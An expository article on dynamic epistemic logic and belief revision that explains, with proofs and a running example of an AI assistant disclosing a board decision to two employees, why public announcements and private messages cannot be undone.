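# Why disclosures cannot be undone in dynamic epistemic logic and belief revision theory

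## What is an epistemic state, and what would it mean to restore one?

Dynamic epistemic logic studies how messages and other events change what people or computer systems know about the world and about one another. Belief revision theory studies how someone should change their beliefs when new information arrives, especially when it contradicts something they already accept. Both fields use exact mathematical models, so both can ask precisely whether anything can restore the earlier situation once someone has disclosed a fact. A short proof shows that if the disclosure was a true statement that everyone heard together, and it told someone something new, no later statement of that kind can cancel it. For private messages, lies and changes of mind, the answer varies. It also depends on which of several things "restore" means.

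### How the two theories arose

The logic of knowledge goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962. It could describe who knew what at a given moment, but Plaza recalls in *Dynamic epistemic logics* that the systems in use before 1989 could not describe how communication changed what people knew. In 1989 Plaza introduced "public communications", which logicians now call public announcements. These are true statements that everyone hears and that everyone knows everyone hears. In *To Be Announced*, van Ditmarsch (2020) calls the newer name a misnomer, because the event need not involve speech or a speaker (it can be a light that everybody sees go on), and the information has to be true but nobody has to be sincere.

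Two other logicians, Gerbrandy and Groeneveld, independently developed a similar logic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, theirs also covered messages that reach only some of the agents, the people or systems whose knowledge the model describes. Most later work builds on Baltag, Moss and Solecki's 1998 paper, *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*. The paper models events with the same kind of structure as states of knowledge, because people can be unsure which event is taking place much as they can be unsure of the facts. This allows it to treat whispered messages, suspicions and deceptions in one system. For simplicity, it covers only purely epistemic events, which change what agents know or believe but no other facts.

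Belief revision theory has separate origins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it to computer scientists who needed procedures for updating databases and to philosophers, notably Isaac Levi in the 1970s, who asked what a rational change of belief requires. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) introduced the framework that still forms the field's core, known as AGM after their initials. They asked how to remove a sentence from a body of beliefs and how to add one.

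Work in the AGM tradition usually concerns one agent's beliefs about plain facts. Dynamic epistemic logic also handles several agents and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) explains.

### Possible worlds and knowledge

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant that has access to the minutes of board meetings. The assistant knows *p*, "yesterday the board accepted the takeover offer". Ben and Carla, two employees, do not know whether *p*. Because *p* is about yesterday, nothing that anyone does today can make it false. (A leaked password would be a different matter, since its owner could simply change it.)

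A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as some agent can tell. If *p* is the only fact in question, two worlds are enough: call them *w*, where the board accepted the offer, and *v*, where it did not. A Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke, consists of a set of worlds, a list of which facts hold in which world, and for each agent a relation that links every world to the worlds the agent could not rule out if that world were the real one. Here the model looks like this:

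- The worlds are *w* and *v*. The fact *p* holds in *w* only, and *w* is the actual world.
- For the assistant, *w* links only to itself and *v* links only to itself. Whichever world is real, the assistant can tell.
- For Ben, *w* links to both worlds and so does *v*. The same goes for Carla.

An agent knows a sentence at a world if the sentence is true in all the worlds that the agent cannot rule out from there. At *w*, the assistant can rule out every world except *w*, so it knows *p*. Ben cannot rule out either *w*, where *p* is true, or *v*, where *p* is false, so he does not know whether *p* is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* uses a nearly identical model to show that eliminating possibilities tends to increase certainty and adding them tends to decrease it. A public announcement of *p* deletes the worlds where *p* is false, leaving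 only *w*. To make Ben ignorant again, some event would have to bring back a world like *v*.

The definition of knowledge also covers knowledge about what others know. In both worlds the assistant knows whether *p*, and Ben considers no other worlds, so Ben knows that the assistant knows whether *p*. Carla knows that Ben knows this, and so on without end. A sentence is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the model, this means that the sentence is true in every world reachable from the actual world by following any agents' links for any number of steps. If the assistant tells Ben and Carla about the board in one meeting, *p* becomes common knowledge. If it writes to each of them separately, and neither hears of the other message, both know *p* but Ben does not know that Carla does.

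The two-world model therefore tacitly assumes that Ben and Carla are certain the assistant has the answer. If Ben had doubts, the modeller would have to add two more worlds that the assistant cannot tell apart, one with the same facts as *w* and one with the same facts as *v*. This is possible because worlds can agree on every plain fact and still differ in what the agents know.

Let *q* be "the offered price was above 50 dollars a share", which can be true or false whether or not the board accepted the offer. There are now four worlds: accepted at a high price, accepted at a low price, refused at a high price and refused at a low price. Suppose the first is the actual world and the assistant knows both facts. Then the assistant's relation links each world only to itself, while Ben's and Carla's relations each link every world to all four. A disclosure can now be partial. If someone tells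 Ben and Carla "if the board accepted, the offered price was above 50 dollars a share", this rules out only the world where the board accepted at a low price, and they still know neither *p* nor *q*.

### When two models count as one state

An epistemic state is everything a formal model records about what agents know or believe, including what they believe about one another and how they would revise their beliefs. In the simplest setting, it is a Kripke model with one world marked as actual, which is how van Ditmarsch uses the term. Two different models can represent the same information. If we draw *v* twice in the two-world model, with the same facts and with Ben and Carla unable to rule out either copy, nobody's knowledge changes.

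Such models are called bisimilar. Two models are bisimilar if their worlds can be paired, actual world with actual world, so that three conditions hold. First, paired worlds have the same plain facts. Second, whenever an agent has a link from one world to another in the first model, the same agent has a link in the second model from the first world's partner to a partner of the other world. Third, the same holds with the two models swapped. A world may have several partners, as *v* does when somebody draws it twice. Every statement about facts and agents' knowledge has the same truth value in bisimilar models, including statements about what agents would know after further events. Baltag and colleagues conclude that "we can regard them as the same". Conversely, if every such statement has the same truth value in two finite models, the models are bisimilar.

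Their example is a puzzle about three children, each of whom can see only the others' faces. A and B are muddy and C is clean. In one version, A and B announce to everyone that they do not know whether they are muddy, and later that they do. In another, they share the first message only with each other, while C watches and suspects what they are saying, and then make the second announcement publicly. The two versions end in different but bisimilar models, so an epistemic state need not record how the agents reached it. Restoring a state after a disclosure means reaching a model bisimilar to the original, which does not require that the disclosure never happened.

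### Belief, belief sets and plausibility

Knowledge in these models is always true because the actual world is among the worlds the agent cannot rule out, but belief can be false. If Ben is convinced that the board refused the offer when it did not, he believes that it refused but does not know it.

To represent this, logicians add a plausibility order, which ranks the possible worlds from most to least believable, with ties allowed. An agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Adam Grove with the image of this ranking as concentric spheres, with the most plausible worlds on the innermost one. Suppose Ben puts the two worlds where the board refused on the innermost sphere, the world where it accepted at a high price on the next, and the world where it accepted at a low price on the outermost. He believes that the board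 refused and has no opinion about the price. If he then learns from a source he trusts completely that the board accepted, he considers only the worlds where it did, and the most plausible of those has a high price. He therefore comes to believe *q* as well, although nobody mentioned the price.

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which contains every sentence the agent accepts and everything that follows from those sentences. If Ben accepts that the board refused, and that a refusal means Monday's staff meeting will go ahead, then his belief set also contains the sentence that the meeting will go ahead. No real person draws every consequence of what they accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Levi's answer, that a belief set lists what someone is committed to believing, which is more than what they have thought of. AGM defines expansion (add a sentence), revision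 (add it and keep the beliefs consistent) and contraction (give a sentence up).

A plausibility order determines a belief set, but different orders can produce the same belief set. Suppose Ben and Carla agree that the board probably refused, but Carla ranks "accepted at a low price" above "accepted at a high price" and Ben ranks them the other way round. Their belief sets about the board's decision and the price are identical. If both learn that the board accepted, they will disagree about the price.

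### Three grades of restoration

Suppose the assistant tells Ben *p*, Ben comes to believe it, and someone later persuades him that the message was a mistake. How much must return to the way it was for Ben to be back where he started?

The least demanding standard is *loss of the fact*, which requires only that Ben no longer believe *p*. He can meet it without returning to his earlier state. Before the message he believed that the board had refused, and now he may have no view. This standard might be enough for someone whose only worry is that Ben will buy shares because he believes *p*.

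*Restoration of beliefs* requires the same belief set as before. Ben must again believe that the board refused and have no opinion about the price. He must also regain any other belief he dropped along the way and lose any he picked up. In an everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems to happen when a person loses and then regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket.

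*Full restoration* means that the whole epistemic state is as before, and it can fail in two further ways. First, Ben may have his old beliefs but a new ranking underneath, so that the next time he hears that the board accepted, he will expect a low price where he once expected a high one. Second, other people may have noticed. In a card example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob leaves his card face down on a table, goes out for a moment, and on his return thinks Ann may have looked at it, though she has not. Both know the same facts about the cards as before, but the epistemic state is different because Bob is no longer sure what Ann knows. Similarly, if Carla saw Ben reading a message from the assistant, she is no longer sure what Ben knows, and no change in Ben's mind alone will reverse that.

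A result about belief sets can settle at most the two weaker standards, since an AGM belief set contains neither the ranking nor agents' views of one another. If we model knowledge instead of belief, even losing the fact becomes difficult. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the standard form of dynamic epistemic logic as "Once you know a fact, you know it forever." This applies to plain facts like *p*, but Carla's knowledge that Ben is ignorant of *p* can lapse, because Ben can find out.

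### Three things called "undo"

The grades describe how close the result must come to the original state. It is a separate question which means of restoring that state are allowed, and how much a proof of irreversibility establishes depends on the answer.

An inverse operation is one that, applied after a given change, returns every starting state to what it was. Yamada (2026), in *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators*, gives this a precise form for public announcements. Write U<sub>φ</sub> for the rule that takes any model M and returns the model after the announcement of a sentence φ. An inverse would be the announcement of some sentence ψ such that, for every M,

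U<sub>ψ</sub>(U<sub>φ</sub>(M)) = U<sub>φ</sub>(U<sub>ψ</sub>(M)) = M.

The phrase "for every M" makes this a strong requirement, because the same ψ has to work whatever the agents knew at the outset. For example, neither Ben nor Carla might know whether *p* in one starting state, while *p* is already common knowledge in another. A public announcement of *p* turns both into the same state, which contains only the world *w*. No rule that receives only that final state can restore both of the earlier ones.

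A restoring sequence is a series of further events that returns one particular epistemic state to what it was. Somebody who regrets telling Ben about the takeover needs only this, since there is only one earlier state to return to. If an inverse operation exists, it supplies a restoring sequence for every starting state, but a proof that there is no inverse does not show that a given state cannot be restored. Whether a state can be restored also depends on which events are allowed. Yamada's definition allows only another public announcement as the inverse, whereas a restoring sequence might include private messages, lies or events that change the facts.

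People also speak of going back when they only describe how things used to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of belief change. In dynamic change, an agent's beliefs are part of the situation that the new information alters. In static change, the agent learns about a situation that stays fixed. That situation can include the agent's own past beliefs, so a statement about what someone used to believe can be learned without restoring those beliefs. Suppose the assistant has told Carla and Ben that the board accepted, and Carla then says to Ben, "This morning you didn't know whether the board had accepted." The sentence is true and Ben can agree with it, but he still considers possible only those worlds in which the board accepted.

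## Why can no later announcement cancel a public announcement?

Publicly announcing a sentence φ removes every world where φ is false from the model, along with all links to and from those worlds. The remaining worlds keep their plain facts and each agent's links between them. People can announce only what is true in the actual world, so the actual world always remains.

In symbols, let W be the set of worlds and R<sub>a</sub> the links of agent *a*. The announcement of φ replaces them with

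W′ = {*v* in W : φ is true at *v*} and R′<sub>a</sub> = R<sub>a</sub> ∩ (W′ × W′).

A public announcement of φ keeps a world *v* exactly when φ is true at *v* in the old model, even if φ becomes false at *v* in the new one. Logicians write [φ]ψ for "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true".

In the takeover example, Ben and Carla at first cannot rule out any of the four worlds. When the assistant announces *p*, "the board accepted", this removes the two worlds where the board refused and leaves the two where it accepted. Ben and Carla now know *p*, and each knows that the other knows it, but they still don't know the price.

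Suppose the company regrets this and wants to restore the worlds where the board refused. No second announcement can do that, because the rule has no step that adds a world. "The price was above 50 dollars" deletes one more world, and "The board either accepted or refused" deletes none. "The board refused" is false in both remaining worlds, so nobody can truthfully announce it.

### No informative announcement has an inverse

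Yamada turns this observation into a proof about all announcements at once. Write N ≤ M if N is a submodel of M, meaning that deleting worlds from M (possibly none) gives N. Every announcement produces a submodel, so U<sub>φ</sub>(M) ≤ M for every φ and M. Now suppose that some announcement ψ cancels φ. Then for every model M,

M = U<sub>ψ</sub>(U<sub>φ</sub>(M)) ≤ U<sub>φ</sub>(M) ≤ M.

The chain starts and ends with M, so the model in the middle must be M too. Announcing φ therefore deletes nothing from any model, so φ is true in every world of every model, like "the board accepted or it did not". Since φ changes nothing, ψ changes nothing either. This means that only announcements that could never inform anyone have an inverse. Yamada's paper links to a formalization in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

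A long series of corrections does no better than a single one. Yamada proves a composition law: announcing α and then β has the same effect as announcing one more complex sentence,

U<sub>β</sub>(U<sub>α</sub>(M)) = U<sub>α ∧ [α]β</sub>(M).

The combined sentence is "α, and after the announcement of α, β is true", which is not the same as "α and β". Suppose the assistant announces *p* and then "Ben knows that *p*". The combined sentence is "the board accepted, and once everyone has heard this, Ben will know it", which is true in both worlds where the board accepted. "The board accepted and Ben knows it" is false in all four worlds at first, so nobody could have announced it. Applying the law repeatedly compresses any finite series of announcements into one, and the proof above covers that single announcement.

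### Restoring one particular state

The company needs only a sequence of announcements that restores the original model, not an inverse operation. Yamada also shows, for single models, that if announcing φ and then ψ gives back exactly M, then neither announcement alone changes M. However, that result compares models world by world, and a deletion might leave a smaller model that is bisimilar to the original. Counting worlds rules this out for finite models.

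1. Remove every world that no chain of links connects to the actual world. What the agents know, including what they know about each other, does not depend on such worlds.
2. Merge all worlds that are bisimilar to one another. This gives the smallest model of the state. Any two finite bisimilar models shrink to the same smallest model, apart from the names of the worlds. Let *n* be the number of worlds in it.
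3. Announce φ. If φ is true in all *n* worlds, it was already common knowledge and nobody has learned anything. Otherwise at least one world goes and at most *n* − 1 remain.
4. Make any further announcements. Each can only delete more worlds, and repeating steps 1 and 2 afterwards cannot raise the number. The smallest model of the new state therefore always has fewer than *n* worlds, so the new state is not the old one.

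Working with the smallest model is safe because bisimilar models remain bisimilar after the same announcement. In the takeover example, the four worlds differ in their plain facts, so none merge and *n* is 4. Announcing *p* reduces the number of worlds to 2, and no later announcement can raise it.

This argument covers only finite models. An infinite collection can lose members without getting smaller, and for infinite models the conclusion can fail. Suppose the board accepted and neither Ben nor Carla knows it. From the actual world run chains of other worlds, and for every finite length, one chain starts with a link of Ben's and one with a link of Carla's. Ben cannot tell the actual world from the first world of any of his chains, and the same goes for Carla and hers. Along each chain, Ben's links alternate with Carla's, and worlds where the board refused alternate with worlds where it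 accepted, starting with a refusal. At the last world of a chain, the person whose link would come next has none and so knows what the board decided. At every other world, neither of them knows.

Someone first announces a sentence, a clumsy one about who knows what, that is false only in the chains of length one. This removes those chains, and Ben, who had thought that Carla might know whether the board accepted, learns that she does not. Someone then announces "neither Ben nor Carla knows whether the board accepted". This deletes the last world of every chain, so the chains of length two now have length one, those of length three have length two, and so on. The model has its original shape again, and Ben once more thinks that Carla might know. Two truthful public announcements have led back to the starting state, even though Ben learned something from the first.

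No later announcement can cancel the announcement of a plain fact such as *p*. Announcing *p* leaves only worlds where *p* is true, and later announcements only delete worlds, so *p* stays common knowledge, even in infinite models. Yamada shows that a true statement stays true after every possible announcement if and only if it is equivalent to one built from plain facts and their negations using only "and", "or" and "agent *a* knows that". "Ben knows that *p*" has this form, unlike "Ben does not know that *p*", which an announcement can make false.

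### Many starting points, one result

Even someone free to add worlds would not know which ones to add. Suppose an auditor sees only the two accepted worlds that remain after the announcement of *p*. Ben and Carla may have started with all four worlds. They may already have known that the board had not refused a high price, had not refused a low one, or had not refused at all. Or Ben may have known about the acceptance while Carla did not. The announcement turns all of these states into the same two-world model.

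Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Herzig observe in *Before announcement* that an announcement is deterministic but its converse is not. A model and a true sentence determine the model that results from announcing the sentence, but any number of larger models could have produced that same result. A logic that describes what was true before an announcement therefore has to store more than the current model.

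### Announcements that make themselves false

Some announcements look like exceptions because they make knowledge disappear. Before anyone tells Ben about the takeover, he knows that he does not know whether the board accepted. Then someone tells the whole staff, "The board accepted, and Ben doesn't know it." Philosophers call this a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore, who pointed out that it is absurd to say the same thing about oneself.

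The sentence is true in the two accepted worlds and false in the two refused ones, so announcing it deletes the refused worlds, which were the ones that kept Ben from knowing *p*. *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (Holliday and Icard, 2010) explains that a Moore sentence can be true only if the agent considers some world possible where *p* is false, and that learning the sentence deletes all such worlds. The paper quotes Hintikka's 1962 remark that saying the sentence "has the effect of making what is being said false". Logicians call a sentence successful if it stays true whenever someone announces it, and self-refuting if it always becomes false.

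Ben has lost the knowledge of his own ignorance because he is no longer ignorant. The remaining model is the one that announcing *p* alone would have produced. Holliday and Icard report a general result of this kind by Johan van Benthem. For a single agent who always knows what they do and do not know, any announcement has the same effect on a given model as some sentence built only from plain facts, their negations, "and", "or" and "knows". Such sentences are always successful. Announcing a Moore sentence is therefore a strange way of giving ordinary information, and that information is just as hard to take back.

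Holliday and Icard also prove that with one agent, every self-refuting sentence is a Moore sentence, even if its form does not show it. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, connects this result with sentences that may be true but that the agent can never know. Each such sentence φ is equivalent to "φ, and the agent does not know that φ". For a single agent with the standard properties of knowledge, these unknowable sentences are exactly the ones that become false if announced often enough.

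An announcement can falsify itself in more ways when there are several agents. In the muddy children puzzle, once everyone has heard that at least one child is muddy, A and B truthfully announce that neither knows whether she is muddy. Each can then work out the answer from the other's statement, so the announcement is no longer true. The children learn this by ruling out more worlds, without restoring any they had already ruled out.

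A sentence can even become false and then true again. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) shows that repeating the same true announcement can change the truth value of other sentences again and again. At least when the model is finite, these repetitions never restore an earlier state, because each one that has any effect removes worlds. Yamada shows that such a model stops changing after at most as many repetitions as it has worlds.

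### Deleting links instead of worlds

Everything so far assumes that announcements are true. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's version of the logic drops this assumption, keeping all the worlds and deleting only the links that point to worlds where φ is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Technical details of Public Announcement Logic* explains that this allows false announcements because the actual world stays in the model even if φ is false there, so one can still ask what the agents believe at that world. If φ is true, it makes no difference whether one deletes links or worlds, because the two resulting models are bisimilar, as Ågotnes and colleagues note.

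This variant never removes a world, so it looks more promising for an undo, but an announcement still removes links. Suppose someone falsely announces "the board refused" when in the actual world it accepted at a high price. All links to the accepted worlds disappear. Ben and Carla now have links only to refused worlds, so they believe that the board refused. The assistant knew which world was actual, so its only link from that world led back to the same world. That link disappears too. Since an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it has links to, the assistant, now without links, believes every sentence, including contradictions.

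The company then issues a correction, "the board accepted". This deletes the links to the refused worlds but does not restore the links to the accepted ones. Ben and Carla are left with no links, so they too believe everything. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe the same breakdown in the system of Baltag and colleagues. In their example, Alice believes that she locked her office, and Bob tells her that the door was open. She should change her mind, but in the model she comes to believe both that the door was open and that it was not. They trace the fault to the fact that standard updates eliminate possibilities, so an agent who has ruled something out cannot reconsider it.

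Yamada's proof covers this variant too, if N ≤ M also allows N to have fewer links than M. The counting argument then counts the smallest model's links instead of its worlds. If an announcement deletes any link that some chain connects to the actual world, the count falls, and neither later announcements nor merging can raise it. So in a finite model, no series of public announcements, true or false, can restore a state that one of them has altered.

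The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2006 proposal by Steiner that makes agents less gullible by having them ignore any announcement they already believe is false and keep all their links. The assistant would then keep its knowledge after the false announcement. The change would not help Ben and Carla, who had no view about the board when they heard that it had refused. They would believe the false announcement, then take the correction for a falsehood and ignore it.

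## Are private messages also irreversible?

The assistant could also write to Ben alone. Carla might notice that he has received something, or she might suspect nothing. In either case, the model must keep the worlds where *p* is false, because Carla still cannot rule them out. The more general rule that logicians use for private messages can make a model larger as well as smaller, so counting worlds no longer shows that a message is irreversible. The proof instead uses the fact that once Ben knows that the board accepted, no later message to anyone can make him stop knowing it.

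### Event models and product update

The event model of Baltag and colleagues (many papers say "action model") is built much like a Kripke model. It consists of three things:

- a set of possible events, one of which actually takes place;
- for each event, a precondition, which is a sentence that must be true for the event to happen;
- for each agent, a relation that links every event to the events the agent could not rule out if that event were taking place.

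The product update combines a Kripke model with an event model in four steps.

1. Pair every world *x* with every event *e*, and keep the pair (*x*, *e*) only if the precondition of *e* is true at *x*. The pair stands for the world *x* after *e* has happened there.
2. Give (*x*, *e*) the same plain facts as *x*.
3. Give an agent a link from (*x*, *e*) to (*y*, *f*) exactly when the agent has a link from *x* to *y* in the old model and a link from *e* to *f* in the event model.
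4. Mark the pair made of the actual world and the actual event as the new actual world.

In symbols, with R<sub>a</sub> for agent *a*'s links between worlds and Q<sub>a</sub> for the same agent's links between events, steps 1 and 3 are

W′ = {(*x*, *e*) : pre(*e*) is true at *x*},

(*x*, *e*) R′<sub>a</sub> (*y*, *f*) if and only if *x* R<sub>a</sub> *y* and *e* Q<sub>a</sub> *f*.

Step 2 limits the rule to purely epistemic events. Herzig's *Dynamic epistemic logics* also describes a version in which events have postconditions that change plain facts.

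### Three ways of telling Ben

In the earlier two-world model, the board accepted in *w*, the actual world, and refused in *v*. The assistant can tell the two worlds apart, but Ben and Carla cannot.

Suppose first that the assistant tells everyone together. The event model has a single event, *yes*, with the precondition *p*, and every agent links it to itself. The update reduces the two worlds to one, (*w*, *yes*), because *p* is false at *v*, and *p* is now common knowledge. In *Merging Frameworks for Interaction*, van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues (2008) define a public announcement as this sort of one-event model, so the deletion rule is a special case of product update.

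Suppose that Ben asks the assistant whether the board accepted, and Carla sees him read the answer but cannot see it herself. There are two possible events, *yes* with the precondition *p* and *no* with the precondition "not *p*". Ben and the assistant can tell them apart. Carla cannot, so her links connect each event to both. The surviving pairs are (*w*, *yes*) and (*v*, *no*), so two worlds remain. Ben no longer has a link between them and knows *p*. Carla still has the link, so she does not know whether *p*. But Ben knows the answer in both worlds, so she knows that he knows whether *p*.

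Finally, suppose that the assistant writes to Ben secretly. The possible events are *yes* and *nothing*, and the precondition of *nothing* is true everywhere. Ben and the assistant can tell the two apart. Carla links both events to *nothing* alone, because even if the assistant does write to Ben, she is certain that nothing has happened. Three pairs survive: (*w*, *yes*), which is the actual world, (*w*, *nothing*) and (*v*, *nothing*). Their links are as follows:

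- The assistant links each world only to itself.
- Ben links (*w*, *yes*) only to itself. He links each of the other two worlds to both of those two.
- Carla links all three worlds to (*w*, *nothing*) and (*v*, *nothing*).

Ben knows *p*. Carla mistakenly believes that he does not, since she has no link to the actual world. The model has grown from two worlds to three, and no two of the three are bisimilar, so no smaller model can represent the new state. The model grew because it now has to contain both what happened and what Carla thinks happened.

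Counting links does not prove irreversibility either. The original model has ten links, and the model after the secret message has fourteen. Since the number can rise, a later event might lower it again, so the count does not rule out a return to the original state.

A private message can even leave the number of worlds unchanged once bisimilar worlds are merged. Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel, in *The synchronicity of dynamic epistemic logic*, describe an agent who may or may not have learned *p* while another agent wonders about it. With Ben and Carla in these roles, the starting model has four worlds: *p* can be true or false, and in either case Ben may or may not already know which. Carla cannot rule out any of the four. In the actual world, *p* is true and Ben does not know it. Then Ben learns *p*, and Carla cannot tell whether he has learned it or nothing has happened. The product has six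 worlds, but the three in which *p* is true and Ben knows it are bisimilar. Merging them gives back the original four worlds with all their original links, and only the choice of actual world differs. Ben now knows *p*, while Carla knows what she knew before, because she already thought that Ben might know.

### What Ben knew, he still knows

To prove that Ben cannot lose his knowledge, we follow individual links instead of counting them. Suppose that Ben knows *p* at the actual world *x*, and that an event *e* then happens, so the new actual world is (*x*, *e*). By step 3, any world that Ben cannot rule out from there is a pair (*y*, *f*) such that he already had a link from *x* to *y*, meaning that he could not rule out *y* before the event. Because he knew *p*, *p* was true at *y*, and by step 2 it is still true at (*y*, *f*). So *p* is true in every world that Ben cannot rule out, and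 he still knows it.

This holds for any event model, whether the event is a rumour, a lie, a denial or a message to Carla that Ben never hears about. The argument can be repeated after each further event, so it covers every finite series of events, and it also works for infinite models. If a message has taught Ben that *p*, purely epistemic events can never lead back to the state he started in, or even achieve the weakest of the three grades of restoration, in which he merely stops believing *p*.

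The same reasoning covers much of what agents know about each other. A sentence is positive if it has the form in Yamada's theorem, meaning it is built from plain facts and their negations using only "and", "or" and "knows". A true positive sentence stays true after every purely epistemic event, not only announcements. Induction on the sentence's structure proves this.

- Plain facts and their negations have the same truth value at (*x*, *e*) as at *x*.
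- If two sentences both stay true, then so does "the first and the second", and if at least one of them was true, then so does "the first or the second".
- Suppose that the claim holds for a sentence ψ and that Carla knows ψ at *x*. Every world she cannot rule out from (*x*, *e*) is a pair (*y*, *f*) where she had a link from *x* to *y*. So ψ was true at *y* and remains true at (*y*, *f*), which means that Carla still knows ψ.

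"Ben knows whether *p*" is positive because it means "Ben knows that *p* or Ben knows that not *p*". "Carla knows that Ben knows whether *p*" is also positive. So when Carla watches Ben read the answer, what she learns about him is as permanent as what he learns about the board. Common knowledge of a positive sentence also survives, since every chain of links in the new model corresponds to a chain in the old one.

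By contrast, "Ben does not know that *p*" can become false after an update. It is true only if Ben has a link to some world where *p* is false, and although every new link comes from an old one, an old link may not produce a new one. The secret message illustrates two reasons for this. Ben had a link from *w* to *v*. The pair (*v*, *yes*) does not exist, because the precondition fails at *v*. The pair (*v*, *nothing*) does exist, but Ben has no link to it from the actual world because he can tell *yes* from *nothing*.

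Knowledge of somebody's ignorance is just as easily lost. If Carla knows that Ben does not know the answer, she loses that knowledge when she watches him read it. If he reads it secretly, she still believes, now wrongly, that he does not know. Carla can therefore lose knowledge through messages, but only knowledge that depends at least partly on what somebody does not know. Later events can reverse some of these changes.

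### Perfect recall

The proof about Ben used two features of the product update. It does not change plain facts, and it links two new worlds only if the worlds they came from were linked. The second feature is a form of perfect recall, the assumption that agents who can tell two situations apart never lose that ability. If Ben could distinguish two worlds before an event, then afterward he can distinguish any world that came from the first from any world that came from the second.

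van Benthem and colleagues worked out exactly which assumptions about agents come with the product update. They compared it with an older approach in which a single large model contains every way that events could unfold. In place of worlds it has histories, which are finite sequences of events, and each agent has links between histories that the agent cannot tell apart. One can generate such a temporal model by starting with a Kripke model, fixing which sequences of events may occur, and applying the product update over and over. If the same sequences are available in every starting world, the resulting temporal model always has five properties:

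- Plain facts never change.
- Agents never confuse histories that contain different numbers of events. This is called synchronicity.
- If an agent cannot tell history *h* followed by event *e* from history *h*′ followed by event *f*, then the agent could not tell *h* from *h*′ either. This is perfect recall.
- Agents learn nothing by miracle. If an agent once failed to tell a history ending in *e* from one ending in *f*, then *e* and *f* cannot help the agent to separate two other histories that the agent could not already tell apart. (The condition applies only to histories that some chain of agents' links connects to the earlier ones.)
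- Whether an event can happen depends only on the plain facts and on what the agents know or believe. Two histories that agree on all this, and that a chain of links connects, can continue with the same events.

The representation theorem also has a converse. Any temporal model with these five properties comes from some Kripke model and some set of event sequences, provided that each event can follow only finitely many histories of any given length. The framework therefore always gives agents perfect recall, so no event model can represent Ben forgetting what the assistant told him.

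This also appears in the axiom that logicians use to calculate what agents will know after an event. One half states that if Ben considers something possible after the event, then before the event he considered possible a world where some event he cannot tell from the actual one would make it true. This half corresponds to perfect recall, as van Benthem and colleagues show, and the other half corresponds to the absence of miracles.

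Synchronicity implies that Carla always knows how many events have taken place, which is an odd assumption for private messages. Dégremont and colleagues argue that it results from the way van Benthem's group translated event models into temporal ones. They give another translation, in which Carla may not notice an event that leaves her information unchanged. Perfect recall still holds in every model this translation produces, so the irreversibility of what Ben learns does not depend on everybody keeping count of events.

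### Refinements

Because new links descend from old ones, we can describe the effect of messages on an epistemic state as refinement. A refinement has to meet only two of the three conditions for bisimilar models: paired worlds have the same facts, and every link in the new model has a counterpart in the old one, though old links may disappear. Every product update with a purely epistemic event produces a refinement, because we can pair each old world *y* with every (*y*, *f*) that descends from it.

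Bozzelli, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2018), in *Refinement Modal Logic*, explain how a refinement can have more worlds than the original model although the agents in it are at least as well informed. Every refinement results from replacing the model with a bisimilar copy, which may be larger, and then removing parts of it. For the secret message, the larger model has a "message" copy and a "quiet" copy of both *w* and *v*. Ben cannot tell the two message copies apart, nor the two quiet ones, but he can tell a message copy from a quiet one. At all four worlds, Carla considers only the quiet copies possible. This model is still bisimilar to the original, and nobody has learned anything. Deleting the message copy of *v* leaves exactly the three worlds that the secret message produced.

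Conversely, every refinement of a finite model can be produced by some event model. The proof turns the refinement into an event model. Each of its worlds becomes an event, the links stay as they are, and each event's precondition is a sentence that is true in exactly the worlds of the original model that the refinement relation pairs with it. In a finite model such a sentence always exists, if we treat bisimilar worlds as the same. Bozzelli and colleagues did not know whether the result extends to infinite models, where the sentence may not exist. *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance* (van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues, 2025) still states it for finite models only.

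The 2025 paper includes an example that fits the takeover story. Two agents both know *p*, but each is unsure whether the other knows it, as Ben and Carla might be if the assistant had written to them separately. The model of that state needs five worlds, but it is still a refinement of the two-world model in which neither agent knows anything, so some event leads from the two-world model to the five-world one.

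A refinement of a refinement is also a refinement of the original, but this alone does not exclude every return to an earlier model. In Yamada's chain of submodels, no change can be undone because two models that are submodels of each other are the same model. Bozzelli and colleagues give two small models that are refinements of each other but are not bisimilar. Two such models must still agree on all positive sentences, so no return of this kind can take away Ben's knowledge of *p*.

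### When the truth contradicts a belief

The preservation proof does not require Ben's beliefs to be true, so it also applies to false beliefs, where it has an absurd consequence. In Belardinelli and Zhang's example, there are two worlds, one where Alice's office door is closed and the actual one, where it is open. Alice believes that she locked the door, so from both worlds she has a link only to the closed one. Bob then tells her that the door was open. The event model has one event, whose precondition is that the door is open, and Alice has a link from that event to itself. Only the open world survives the update. Alice's only link from that world led to the closed one, so she now has no links and believes every sentence.

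No later update can make Alice's beliefs consistent, because every new link has to come from an old one and she has none. "Alice believes that the door is open and not open" is a positive sentence, with "believes" in place of "knows", so the preservation result guarantees that it stays true.

Secret messages can lead to the same breakdown even if everyone starts out with true beliefs. After the assistant secretly writes to Ben, Carla has links only to the two worlds in which nothing happened. If someone now announces "Ben knows that the board accepted", the announcement deletes both worlds, because it is true only in the actual one. Carla then has no links left, so she believes every statement. In real life she would be surprised and then conclude that somebody must have told Ben.

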